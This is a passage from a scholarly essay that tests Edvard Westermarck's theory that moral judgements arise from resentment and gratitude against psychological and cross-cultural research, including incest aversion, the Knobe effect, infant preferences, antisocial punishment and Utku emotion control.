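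Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) studied people who had grown up in communal children's houses on Israeli kibbutzim. Those who had lived longer with unrelated children of the opposite sex had stronger moral objections to sex between peers raised together. The sample was small, and the kibbutz evidence is disputed. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised this way for a 2009 article, and many remembered feeling attracted or indifferent to their peers rather than averse.

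Aversion does not always determine people's moral judgements. In 2011 Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman described dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. According to Landy and Goodwin, participants' beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their answers better than the strength of their disgust or sympathy did. People may condemn incest partly out of aversion and still let other considerations outweigh that aversion.

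The incest studies give moderate support to the view that a feeling can make people think an act wrong without giving them a reason to think so. But the feeling that develops between siblings is a sexual aversion, which makes people want to keep away from something and contains no hostility towards a person who has caused pain. Westermarck thought that the aversion could lead to hostility, because people tend to dislike anyone whose conduct repels them. The 2003 study did not test this, since it measured only moral judgements. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that childhood co-residence makes people angrier at incestuous couples, and that the anger then makes them judge the couples more harshly.

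Findings on similar acts conflict. Olatunji and colleagues describe experiments by Royzman's group in which religious violations that carried no risk of disease aroused hardly any nausea but a strong desire to retaliate. Salvo and colleagues cite work by Roger Giner-Sorolla and others in which sexual immorality predicted disgust independently of anger. If anger is the missing step, the incest findings support Westermarck's theory of moral disapproval. If disgust alone is enough, they fit Prinz's theory better, because Prinz never restricted moral emotions to what Westermarck called retributive emotions, which answer a cause of pain with hostility or a cause of pleasure with friendliness.

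## Gratitude and the judgement of helpful acts

Suppose another man on the platform helps the old woman to her feet and misses his own train. The woman is grateful to him, and the passenger who was angry with the runner thinks the helper did something good. On Westermarck's theory, the passenger praises the helper out of a friendly emotion similar to gratitude, just as he condemns the runner out of resentment.

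Westermarck defended the link between disapproval and resentment with long discussions of revenge, forgiveness and punishment. He offered hardly any argument for the link between approval and gratitude. He expected readers to accept it "without much hesitation", because nobody doubts that people who praise someone are well disposed towards him.

### Why kindliness is rarer than resentment

Westermarck admitted that the friendly emotion is much less common than resentment. He observed that anybody can make an animal angry, but an animal is friendly only towards certain individuals, and many species show no sign of such friendliness. He explained this by natural selection. Resentment is useful to any animal, but only some species benefit from living in groups, and even they have "many enemies but few friends".

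The gap is wider when the harm or benefit falls on someone else. Westermarck repeated a report from Darwin of a troop of monkeys that attacked an eagle for seizing a young monkey. He also cited the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who saw a weak little chimpanzee hit out at a man for punishing another ape. But he found no sign of lower animals becoming friendly towards someone out of pleasure at that individual's kindness to another animal.

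He thought that people, too, feel resentment on another's behalf more readily than kindliness. Concern for others evolved to protect them, so their pain arouses it more easily than their pleasure does. Someone who would pity a friend in trouble may also, out of envy, dislike seeing him prosper, and may even be angry with the person who helped him. Craig Parks and Asako Stone found a related reaction in 2010. Participants in their group games wanted to expel members who gave a lot to the common pool and took little from it, often because these members made everyone else look bad.

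None of this refutes the theory, because a rare emotion can still give rise to a concept. But Westermarck also held that moral concepts began with emotions felt by a whole society, and that public disapproval was far more impressive than public approval. He thought that people call approval "moral" only by analogy with disapproval. He therefore gave much less reason to believe that the concept of goodness came from shared kindliness than that the concept of wrongness came from shared anger.

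### Kindness that nobody can demand

Adam Smith also treated the two halves differently. Although merit and demerit mirror each other in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he thought people may use force to secure justice but not kindness. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the legitimacy of using force to ensure justice*, he says justice "may be extorted by force" because violating it does real harm to particular people. Elsewhere in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* he denies that one equal may force another to show even the most ordinary degree of kindness. On this view, the old woman may hold on to the runner's coat until a policeman comes, but she may not force a bystander to carry her bag.

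Smith applied this even to gratitude. If the man who helped the old woman later falls on hard times, and she could easily help him but doesn't, she is guilty of the blackest ingratitude. Spectators will dislike and disapprove of her. But she has done him no positive harm, so Smith thought that they would not share any resentment he felt, and that nobody should force her to help.

Smith's ungrateful woman is a difficult case for Westermarck, who thought that all moral disapproval is a form of resentment. He quoted the Greek historian Polybius, who said that people are offended when they see someone harm his rescuer, but Smith's woman only fails to act. Westermarck would have to say that spectators do resent her, though too mildly to want her punished by law. That is believable, since her neglect may hurt the man who helped her.

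Westermarck agreed with Smith that some good acts go beyond duty. Many moralists had denied this because they thought everyone ought to do the best he can. On their view, if missing the train was the best thing the second man could do, it was no more than his duty. Westermarck blamed this doctrine partly on Protestant theology, which taught that nobody can do more than God requires, and partly on philosophers' wish to preach the highest morality they could imagine. He argued that a law loses much of its force if nobody can enforce it, so a moral law that commanded perfection would have no practical effect. He added that people who think constantly about duty tend to become "inhuman, intolerant, indeed intolerable".

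His theory easily explains such acts because it traces "good" and "ought" to different emotions. The passenger feels warmly toward the man who missed his train but is not angry with the people who caught it.

It is less certain how much warmer people feel towards someone who does more than his share. Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley (2014) asked people to judge others who had divided something between themselves and another person. The more selfish the division, the worse participants thought of the divider. But they thought hardly any better of someone who gave away nearly everything than of someone who gave away half, partly because they did not spontaneously compare different degrees of generosity. People may therefore notice that an act goes beyond duty without approving of it much more when the sacrifice is greater.

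### What makes people grateful

Psychologists have mostly studied gratitude in people who have received help. In 1968 Abraham Tesser, Robert Gatewood and Michael Driver gave people stories about favours and varied the giver's intention, the burden on the giver and the value of the favour. All three affected how grateful people expected to feel. Alex Wood and colleagues (2008) found the same pattern in daily life when 113 people recorded the help they received over two weeks. They were more grateful for help that seemed valuable, burdensome to the giver and sincerely meant.

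These results support Strawson's view that gratitude is a response to goodwill. The old woman gets the same help whether or not the man misses his train, but she will probably be more grateful if he does, since his sacrifice shows how much he was willing to do for her.

Westermarck was right to separate gratitude from a feeling of debt. Philip Watkins and colleagues (2006) asked people to imagine favours from givers who expected different amounts in return. When the giver expected more, people felt more indebted but less grateful. For example, if a man lends his neighbour a ladder and hints that he would like his fence painted, the neighbour may paint it without feeling very grateful.

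Gratitude seems to make people want to help those who have helped them. Lawrence Ma, Richard Tunney and Eamonn Ferguson (2017) combined 91 studies with more than 18,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.37 between gratitude and helpful behaviour. The association was stronger for helping the benefactor than for helping other people. This is good evidence for a retributive emotion in the person who was helped. But Westermarck held that moral approval is disinterested, so evidence about what an onlooker feels is more important.

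### What an onlooker feels

The passenger on the platform has received nothing from the man who helped the old woman, so he owes him no thanks. English has the word "indignation" for the anger people often feel on behalf of strangers, but it has no everyday word for gratitude on a stranger's behalf. Critics can therefore accept that the passenger approves of the helper but deny that his approval is anything like gratitude.

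Two other emotions, admiration and elevation, might explain how people judge helpful acts. Elevation is Haidt's term for the warm, uplifted feeling people get from seeing someone act with great moral goodness. Sara Algoe and Haidt (2009) compared both emotions with gratitude. Grateful people mainly wanted to repay their benefactor and be closer to them. People who felt elevation wanted to be better people and do good to others, while people who admired somebody's skill wanted to work harder at their own goals.

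Simone Schnall, Jean Roper and Daniel Fessler (2010) tested how elevation affects behaviour. When the experimenter asked for help with a tedious task, participants who had watched a film clip about a person's good deeds helped for about twice as long as those who had watched a comedy or a neutral clip. The experimenter had nothing to do with the good deeds. If approval is elevation, it isn't a retributive emotion, because it leads people to be kind to others without repaying the person who was kind first.

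Admiration is easier for Westermarck to deal with. He noted that people often admire genius, strength or even accidental success more intensely than virtue. Someone can admire a burglar's skill with locks without thinking it good of him to use it, so admiration alone is not moral approval. But Westermarck also said that people admire courage whatever its purpose, and that this admiration had made courage a virtue in its own right. In that case at least, praise began with admiration rather than gratitude for a benefit.

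The best reply to the critics is that gratitude has several parts, and only some of them are limited to the person who was helped. Only the old woman can accept the man's help as a favour to her and owe him thanks, but anyone can wish him well because of what he did. The passenger may hope that he catches the next train, and may be annoyed if the woman walks off without thanking him. Smith's idea of sympathetic gratitude covers this case, and Westermarck quoted Hutcheson's earlier description of moral approval as "attended with desire of the agent's happiness".

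Some experiments show that people reward kindness to others. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski (2000) had students play a game in which they could give money to another player who could never repay them directly. The students gave more often to players who had been generous to someone else. Goodwill towards a benefactor should lead people to act this way. But the researchers did not measure the students' feelings, and the students may have given partly to protect their own reputations.

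The reply shows that an onlooker's approval can include a friendly emotion of Westermarck's kind. The passenger probably feels both this emotion and elevation, but the reply does not establish that the friendly emotion, rather than elevation, gave the word "good" its moral meaning.

### Why blame comes more easily than praise

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. The chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. He answers that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make money, and he starts the programme. Half the participants read that the programme would harm the environment, and 82% of them said the chairman harmed it intentionally. The other half read that it would help the environment, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

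Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers. Across the two experiments, people on average rated blame for harmful side effects at 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, and praise for helpful ones at 1.4. The difference in judgements of intention is reliable. It appeared again in Many Labs 2 (2018), a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments with thousands of participants.

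Strawson's account predicts the difference between blame and praise in the two stories, even though the chairman has the same attitude in both and the effects are equally foreseeable. Resentment and gratitude respond to the same kind of thing, but indifference is enough to make resentment fitting if people are entitled to some concern, whereas gratitude requires positive goodwill. A man who treads on a woman's foot because he does not care where he steps deserves blame, but he deserves no thanks if he happens to step on a wasp that was about to sting her.

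Westermarck's account doesn't easily explain why people disagree about whether the chairman acted intentionally. For Westermarck, beliefs about an act and its motive shape the emotion, but Knobe's results suggest that a moral judgement can also influence what people believe about intention. Perhaps anger at the chairman makes the harm look more deliberate. Liane Young and colleagues (2006) tested this in a small group of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have blunted emotions. The patients showed the usual difference between the harmful and helpful versions, which suggests that the difference doesn't require a normal emotional response.

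Praise and blame also differ when people act on impulse. In experiments by David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey (2003), participants read about a man who smashes a car window in uncontrollable anger, or who gives a homeless man his only jacket out of uncontrollable sympathy. Participants blamed the first man less than someone who smashed a window calmly, but praised the second as much as someone who gave away his jacket after thinking about it. The researchers proposed that people assume the angry man would rather not have such impulses, while the sympathetic man is happy to have his. If so, both praise and blame depend on what a person really wants. Westermarck could accept that, because he thought moral judgements are ultimately about a person's will.

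### Infants and young children

If people are naturally disposed to like those who help others, they might show this before they learn moral words. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

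The infants might have chosen the helper only because they disliked the hinderer, so Hamlin's team paired each character with one that had neither helped nor hindered. At both ages, seven of eight infants preferred the helper to the neutral character, and seven of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer. In a 2010 study, however, three-month-olds looked less at a hinderer than at a neutral character but did not look more at a helper. Together, these findings may suggest that people dislike hinderers before they like helpers, much as Westermarck might have expected.

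The samples were very small, and a far larger study has since cast doubt on the basic result. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) reports a replication by ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, with a final sample of 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months from 37 laboratories. About 49% of infants in the main condition chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The infants watched videos instead of the live show used in the original study, so the result doesn't rule out every early preference for helpers, but it is much stronger evidence about the hill experiment than the original 28 choices.

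The evidence from older children is better. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018) showed three- and four-year-olds a live puppet show about a duck trying to open a box with a toy inside. One rabbit tried to help and another jumped on the lid to keep it shut, and either could fail. In two experiments with 195 children, both age groups usually said that the rabbit who meant to help was nicer and that the other should get in trouble, even when both rabbits had failed.

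In a third experiment, 100 children compared two rabbits with the same intention but different results. Only the four-year-olds who compared two well-meaning rabbits reliably took the result into account. By age four, children may give more weight to success when they credit someone for helping than when they blame someone for hindering.

The children were less consistent about which rabbit they liked than about which was nicer or should get in trouble. This is a problem for the idea that calling someone nice simply expresses friendliness towards them, although a small child may also like a rabbit for unrelated reasons, such as its red shirt. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin did not ask which rabbit deserved a reward. Hamlin and colleagues had tested something closer to this in 2011, when they asked toddlers aged about one and a half to two to give a treat to one of two puppets. The toddlers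 tended to give it to the puppet that had helped somebody else, and when asked to take a treat away, they tended to take it from the one that had not.

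## Differences between cultures in what is condemned and praised

Most participants in the experiments described so far were Americans or Europeans. Westermarck drew on reports from all over the world, and the moral differences he found in them were one of his main reasons for denying that any moral judgement is objectively true.

In *Ethical Relativity*, Westermarck started from a point his opponents accepted. If an act is objectively wrong, it is wrong whoever judges it, so two people who disagree about it cannot both be right. But he admitted that disagreement alone does not prove that there is no objective answer, since people once disagreed about whether the earth moves. He thought the reasons for moral disagreement mattered, so he tried to separate the disagreements that more knowledge would settle from those that would remain.

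### Disagreements about facts

Many nomadic hunting peoples used to kill or abandon parents who had become too old or ill to keep up with the group, a custom Westermarck's readers would have thought atrocious. He pointed out that such groups often had no way of taking the old people with them, and that when food ran short it seemed more reasonable for the old to die than the young. The old people commonly approved of the custom and sometimes insisted on it. Some peoples kept it up after they had grown richer, partly out of habit and partly to end lingering misery. Hunters who left their fathers behind might therefore have cared about them as much as Londoners cared about theirs.

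Human sacrifice depended more on beliefs. It usually took place during sieges, epidemics, famines and storms at sea, when people thought a god wanted to kill them and might accept one life in place of many. Westermarck called it a method of life insurance. He thought it absurd, but hardly crueller than sending thousands of soldiers to die for their country.

Religious beliefs also explain why Christians condemned suicide so severely. Pagan Rome had no law against suicide by ordinary citizens, but Christians came to believe that anyone who took his own life defied God in his last moments and died with no time to repent.

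Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe regions of Madagascar where people believe that incest makes crops fail and children die, even if the couple did not know they were related. People there treat the couple's ignorance as irrelevant, but if someone breaks a neighbour's bucket, they care whether he did it on purpose.

Responses to the trolley problem also differ between cultures. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. About four-fifths of people in earlier studies approved of diverting it, but the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice the one man. One explanation, reported in *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster 2021), is that the Yali feared the dead man's relatives would take revenge. If so, a Yali villager who leaves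 the trolley alone may be considering the likely number of deaths as carefully as an American who diverts it.

Westermarck's method works less well when a belief and a feeling have developed together. He traced the death penalty for homosexual acts in Christian countries to the ancient Hebrews, who associated such acts with the temples of a rival religion. He also thought many people felt an aversion to these acts, but not one strong enough to produce such harsh laws by itself. This history may be correct, but it does not show that the condemnation would end if the religious belief did. People who learned to hate something for a religious reason may still hate it after they stop believing, and then it is hard to say whether their disagreement with others is about facts.

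### How far concern extends

Once he had set these cases aside, Westermarck found that the basic rules were much the same everywhere. Every society prohibited killing and theft, and praised generosity. The rules differed mainly in whom they protected. In small tribal societies they usually covered only members of the group, and people often admired a man for killing or robbing an outsider. Athens punished the deliberate killing of a citizen with death, but that of a non-citizen only with exile. Churches on the Baltic coast once held prayers for plenty of shipwrecks, because the local people had a right to whatever washed ashore.

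Westermarck thought these rules came to protect more people mainly because concern for others had spread. As societies grew and traded, people met more foreigners and found they had much in common. The psychologist William McDougall objected that nationalism had grown even as modern travel multiplied such meetings. Westermarck replied that even modern nationalists treated foreigners far better than people had when nations rarely met. His reply is fair about the long run, but it does not show that contact caused the improvement, since trade, stronger governments and fear of retaliation could also have contributed.

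Many philosophers credited reason with extending moral concern to foreigners. The Stoics argued that all human beings share reason and are therefore fellow citizens of one world. Westermarck suspected that the Stoics' feelings had changed first. They lived in empires that had already brought many nations under one government and one culture, and he doubted that anyone would ask why foreigners should have fewer rights without already caring about them a little.

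Westermarck's definition of moral disapproval requires it to be impartial, which seems inconsistent with morally disapproving of cheating a neighbour but not of cheating a foreigner. He answered that impartiality requires only that the rule be the same whoever applies it, so a man who thinks he may cheat foreigners has to accept that foreigners may cheat him. Westermarck saw nothing unreasonable in doing more for his own family and country than for others, so long as he allowed everyone else to do the same.

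Westermarck's other main example was the treatment of animals. As late as 1824 Sir Robert Peel argued in Parliament against a ban on bull-baiting. Westermarck thought attitudes had softened since then partly because people had stopped believing that God made animals for human use, and partly because they pictured animals' suffering more vividly. But he did not expect everyone to end up agreeing. He thought two people can know exactly what a hunted fox goes through and still differ in how much they pity it, just as two people can know equally well how dangerous a cliff path is and only one of them be afraid of it. If so, more knowledge will not make their moral judgements agree.

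### Wrongs far away and wrongs by one's own parents

Westermarck inferred what people felt from their laws and customs, whereas Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked people directly in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*. They read seven short stories to 237 adults in two indigenous South American societies, a Fijian island community, rural communities in Indonesia and Melanesia, a Ukrainian village, and cities in California. The stories described a man's actions, such as beating his wife without provocation, cheating a stranger at a market or raping a woman he didn't know.

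The participants first rated how bad the act was on a five-point scale, and on average about 95% of them called it bad or extremely bad. They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they were distant in time or place. The authority's approval reliably made judgments less severe in four societies, and the results in the other three were in the same direction. But people generally still thought the acts were bad. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings the most and the Fijians the least, with the Californians in between.

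These results fit Westermarck's view that concern weakens with distance. Missing facts do not explain the milder ratings, because learning that a theft took place in another country gives people no reason to excuse it. The results also raise a problem for the test that psychologists used on psychopaths, which assumes that ordinary adults think moral rules hold regardless of what an authority says.

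Westermarck expected the emotion to fade with distance but the judgement to stay the same. He observed that people are angrier about an injury they witness than one they read about in a newspaper, yet admit that both are equally bad. Fessler's participants did not seem to correct for distance in this way. This suggests that feelings and judgements are more closely connected than Westermarck claimed, provided that weaker feelings caused the milder ratings of distant wrongs. The researchers did not measure feelings, so that cause remains a guess.

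The way the questions were asked may also have contributed to the result. Everyone rated the act first and then heard the three variations in the same order, and a person who has just rated a theft may assume that a second question about it calls for a different answer. Some participants may have reported what people in the distant place would think instead of what they themselves thought. Fessler and colleagues doubt this, partly because people tend to believe that morals were stricter in the past, which should have made the old offences seem worse. But someone can believe that his grandparents were stricter about most things yet more tolerant of wife-beating.

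*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked 301 Chinese and 273 American adults to rate 24 kinds of misconduct, such as hurting someone's feelings and not apologising. The offender was the participant's parent, their boss, a colleague or a salesperson. The Chinese participants judged parents more leniently than the Americans did, and judged the other offenders more harshly. The difference was moderate (partial η² = 0.08, meaning it accounted for about 8% of the variation left after the other effects in the analysis).

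The Chinese participants may simply have been partial to their own parents. Or they may have believed that all parents are entitled to say things to their children that a salesperson may not say to a customer, a belief that would count as impartial in Westermarck's sense. The researchers would have had to ask about other people's parents as well to distinguish these explanations. The Americans were also 16 years older on average, so age may explain some of the difference.

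### Punishing accidents

Westermarck knew that many societies had punished people for injuries they caused by accident. He did not count this as a difference in basic moral feeling, because he thought resentment makes allowance for accidents once people stop to think.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested how much intentions matter. They told stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small traditional communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. In the stories, a man took someone's bag, poisoned a village well, hit someone or ate forbidden food. In some versions he meant to do it or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason to avoid it.

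Across all ten societies, intention or motive raised the odds of a judgement one point harsher about fivefold. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village. Among Himba herders in southern Africa and the people of Yasawa in Fiji, it was too small to be statistically reliable. The effect also varied with the offence. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by seven for poisoning the well, but only by about 1.5 for eating forbidden food.

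The last set of figures supports Barrett and Saxe's later argument that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. Clark Barrett led the 2016 study, and he and Saxe pointed out in their review that its results varied more with the kind of offence than with how much each society cared about intentions in general. People in all ten societies blamed a man in a story less for hitting someone if he did it in self-defence, or to get past them and put out a fire. They disagreed more about honest mistakes. In Los Angeles, people almost completely excused a man who hit someone because he wrongly believed that his son was under attack, but people in most of the other societies did not.

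Some of these differences probably come from circumstances. Where water is scarce, people may think that nobody should put anything into a well without being certain it is safe. They would then blame a man for carelessness if he poisoned it by mistake. A city-dweller might agree if he had to drink from the well.

Another explanation is that payment for an accident need not express disapproval. In village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, a person who has injured someone by accident pays compensation, usually with help from relatives, so that the two families can live in peace. Villagers hand serious or repeat offenders over to state courts, which do examine intentions. American law can similarly require a company to compensate someone it injured even though nobody was at fault, while a jury can add punitive damages to express its outrage at reckless behaviour.

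Barrett and Saxe also discuss work by Cameron Curtin and colleagues (2020), who searched ethnographic records for societies that imposed the same penalty for a harm, usually a death, whether or not anyone intended it. They found such rules in 16 of the 38 societies with enough information. In 45 of 71 societies, they found evidence that people held a whole group guilty for what one member did. Curtin's team also reanalysed the ten-society data and found that people in societies with closer kinship ties were less willing to excuse accidents and mistakes.

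Westermarck was right that punishing accidents seldom reflects a difference in basic moral feeling, but his explanation, that people fail to consider intentions, was too simple. American lawmakers made people liable for injuries by their escaped wild animals because they decided that anyone who keeps a tiger should pay for the harm it does if it gets out, not because they overlooked intentions. Communities that demand payment for an accidental death may have thought about their rules just as carefully.

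### Punishing people who contribute

The widest differences appeared in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008), an experiment in which 1,120 students in 16 cities played a game for money in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so putting in one token left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group 0.6 better off. If all four put in everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

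In one version of the game, players saw what the others had contributed and could then punish them anonymously. Each token a player spent on punishment took three tokens from the person punished.

Players in all the cities punished those who had contributed less than they had, and the severity differed only slightly between cities. But some players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham hardly ever did this. In Muscat and Athens, some of the most generous players received as much punishment as the least generous. Such punishment discouraged people from contributing. The average contribution was 18 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens, and the correlation between such punishment and contributions across the 16 cities was −0.90.

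Revenge explains part of this punishment of generous players. In most of the cities, players who were punished in one round were more likely to punish generous players in the next, perhaps because they assumed those players had punished them. The students also punished generous players more harshly in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where people had less confidence in the police and courts.

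The experiment doesn't show that students in Athens thought generosity was wrong. A player who retaliates against someone he believes has punished him feels resentment on his own behalf, and Westermarck would not have called that moral disapproval. The results are better evidence of when people act on resentment than of what they morally condemn. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including dislike of people who make others look bad, which fits Parks and Stone's finding that groups sometimes want to expel their most generous members.

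Later research has complicated the cultural explanation. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis connected the results with democracy, but students in the Chinese city of Chengdu seldom punished generous players. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran similar games in southern Europe, where such punishment is common. It again damaged cooperation in the ordinary game, but the chance to punish raised contributions substantially when the group's earnings depended on its lowest contribution. *The cost of noise* reports that players punished generous players more when punishments did not reliably have their intended effect.

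*Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* (2025) found that people cooperated slightly more in societies where they thought that others valued honour highly (β = 0.08, 95% CI 0.02 to 0.14). One might have expected the opposite, since revenge is part of a culture of honour in many societies, as Herrmann's team noted. With only 13 societies the estimate is uncertain, but it does not support the idea that honour cultures in general discourage cooperation.

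### What hardly varies

Westermarck's claim that the basic rules are similar everywhere has held up fairly well. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse examined ethnographic records of 60 societies. They looked for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour:

- helping relatives
- being loyal to one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- showing respect
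- dividing things fairly
- leaving other people's property alone

*Trust and Cooperation* summarises their results. The records almost always mentioned these kinds of behaviour, and where they did, people regarded them as good.

*Gods are watching and so what?*, which is about beliefs in divine punishment, warns that databases of this kind often lack information on the exact point a researcher is studying, and that the societies in them are not a representative sample. An ethnographer who expected to find loyalty may also have been quicker to record it. But these problems are unlikely to have hidden many societies that despised courage or thought it bad to return a favour.

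The finding doesn't contradict Westermarck, because a society can apply nearly everything on the list only to its own members. The people who prayed for shipwrecks could have scrupulously respected one another's property. Two societies that praise the same things can also disagree about what to do when those things conflict, for instance whether a man should give evidence against his brother.

Research on the trolley problem found a similar mixture of agreement and difference. Winking and Koster describe a 2020 online survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues in 42 countries. In every country, people were less willing to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley than to divert it with a lever, but countries differed considerably in how willing people were to do either. The survey reached only people who could read and had internet access.

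Winking and Koster put similar questions to people in an indigenous farming village in Nicaragua with about 350 inhabitants. The villagers were more willing than people in earlier studies to accept one death to save five. Unlike most Westerners, they did not think it worse to cause the death by acting than to let it happen. The village has a high death rate among children, many of its older men fought in a civil war, and its people depend heavily on one another for labour and food. Any of these might explain their answers, but it is hard to tell whether they changed what the villagers believed about the situation or how they felt about it. Westermarck's method requires knowing which, and the evidence often does not show this.

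### From disagreement to relativism

Westermarck concluded that some moral disagreements come from differences in feeling, that no knowledge could remove them, and that moral judgements therefore lack the universality of truth. He added that truth has no degrees but goodness does. This second argument is weak, because heights have degrees too and it is still true that Everest is higher than Mont Blanc.

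The main argument needs at least one disagreement that would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. One of the best candidates comes from the American philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that they soon died, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or that they are rewarded after death. He found none, and tentatively concluded that the Hopi cared less about the birds' suffering than he did. But it is difficult to prove that they held no such belief. The Hopi may also have pictured the birds' suffering less vividly, and Westermarck himself thought that how vividly people picture suffering could change their judgements.

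Even a clear case of moral disagreement between cultures would not disprove objective values, because a believer in them can say that one side is insensitive, as a colour-blind man is insensitive to red. Westermarck replied that a difference in people's eyes can explain why they see colours differently, without anyone having to change his view of what the object is really like. He thought that nothing comparable could show which of two people has the right amount of pity. This is a strong challenge, but the lack of a test does not prove that there is no right amount.

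Other philosophers reply that well-informed and impartial people would eventually agree. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the idea of objective moral truth depends on this kind of agreement among fully rational people. He took some hope from questions that people once argued over fiercely and now largely agree about, such as slavery.

The history Westermarck describes gives this reply some support. If people came to care more about foreigners once they knew them better, and about animals once they pictured their pain more clearly, then feelings respond to knowledge. In that case, his two kinds of disagreement are not as separate as he supposed, and feelings that differ now might not differ among people who knew much more. But past agreement could have other causes. People who trade together may come to share feelings for the same reason they come to share a language,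 without either side having discovered anything.

The reply also depends on what "impartial" means. If it means caring equally about everybody, then impartial people will agree about a great deal, but only because the definition excludes anyone who puts their own family first. Westermarck made a similar complaint about Sidgwick, who told him that everyone would accept Sidgwick's moral axioms if their moral consciousness were "sufficiently developed". Westermarck suspected that "sufficiently developed" only meant agreeing with Sidgwick.

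Psychologists have had a similar argument about Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which put abstract principles at the top. People in collectivist societies tend to score lower because they appeal more often to shared conventions. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* describes the objection that Kohlberg had made a Western way of thinking the standard for everyone, and that lower scores in these societies don't show less developed moral reasoning.

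In Westermarck's weaker sense, an impartial person only has to allow others the preferences he allows himself, which makes agreement much less likely. Suppose a father can rescue either his own daughter or three children he does not know, and he rescues his daughter. He knows how much the other parents will suffer, and he would not blame any of them for doing the same. A critic who knows everything the father knows may still think he should have saved the three. If they would still disagree however much they learned, anyone who accepts the standard claim has to say that the father acted rightly by one corrected set of feelings and wrongly by another.

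## Whether every culture has resentment and gratitude

Westermarck used the fact that societies condemn different things as evidence for his theory. But if a society had moral concepts and no resentment, he would have been wrong about where moral concepts come from. He thought this impossible. In *Ethical Relativity*, he wrote that it was as certain that all peoples have moral emotions as that they have customs. He left open whether all their languages have matching moral words.

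He was certain because he thought that customs are rules and that people disapprove of anyone who breaks them, so every society with customs must also have disapproval. This assumes part of what he needed to prove. People might keep a rule because they fear a spirit, or because they would be ashamed to break it, without resenting those who do.

Having an emotion is also different from naming it, showing it or approving of it. A waitress may be furious with a rude customer but smile at him and think a good waitress would not have minded. English speakers had no single word for pleasure at other people's misfortunes until they borrowed "Schadenfreude", but they surely felt it. Researchers can record words, behaviour and ideals fairly easily, but they have to infer the feeling from these.

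Some of the best behavioural evidence comes from games that Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) ran in 15 societies, including groups of hunter-gatherers and herders. In one game, a player saw someone divide money unfairly with another person, and could give up some of his own money to make the divider lose more. People in all 15 societies were willing to pay to punish selfishness, though some societies did so far more than others. We would expect this if disinterested resentment is widespread, but the games did not measure what people felt.

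### Anger among the Utku

The Utku, a group of 20 to 35 Inuit who lived by fishing and hunting in the Canadian Arctic, are the best-known apparent exception. The anthropologist Jean Briggs went to live with them in 1963 and described them in *Never in Anger* (1970). A family adopted her, and according to the historian Thomas Dixon in *What is anger?*, she never saw her adoptive father, Inuttiaq, lose his temper with anyone. The Utku laughed or shrugged at accidents that would have enraged an American.

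Briggs did not manage this herself. Some visiting American fishermen, who had already broken one of the camp's two canoes, asked to borrow the other. Inuttiaq told Briggs in private to refuse, and she did. But he had only been imagining a refusal and would never have made one himself, and the Utku were afraid that the Americans would take revenge. The whole camp ostracised her for months afterwards, so discreetly that she found out only by reading two letters they had written. Briggs recalls in *Emotions Have Many Faces* that the letters described her as easily angered and unable to learn how to behave.

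The Utku may have felt anger and controlled it, or they may seldom have felt it. There is good evidence that they controlled it. Small children screamed and threw tantrums, and adults expected them to stop by about the age of six, as they acquired *ihuma*, which means something like reason. One Utku man, Inuttiaq, beat his dogs violently. Some Utku thought that a man who never lost his temper might kill someone if he ever did. They probably wouldn't have feared this if they believed he felt no anger.

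But Briggs also says that order in the camp depended on people feeling the right emotions, not just showing them. Both accounts could be true. A child who learns to hold back his anger at a slight may grow up to think that slights are trivial, and so stop getting angry at them.

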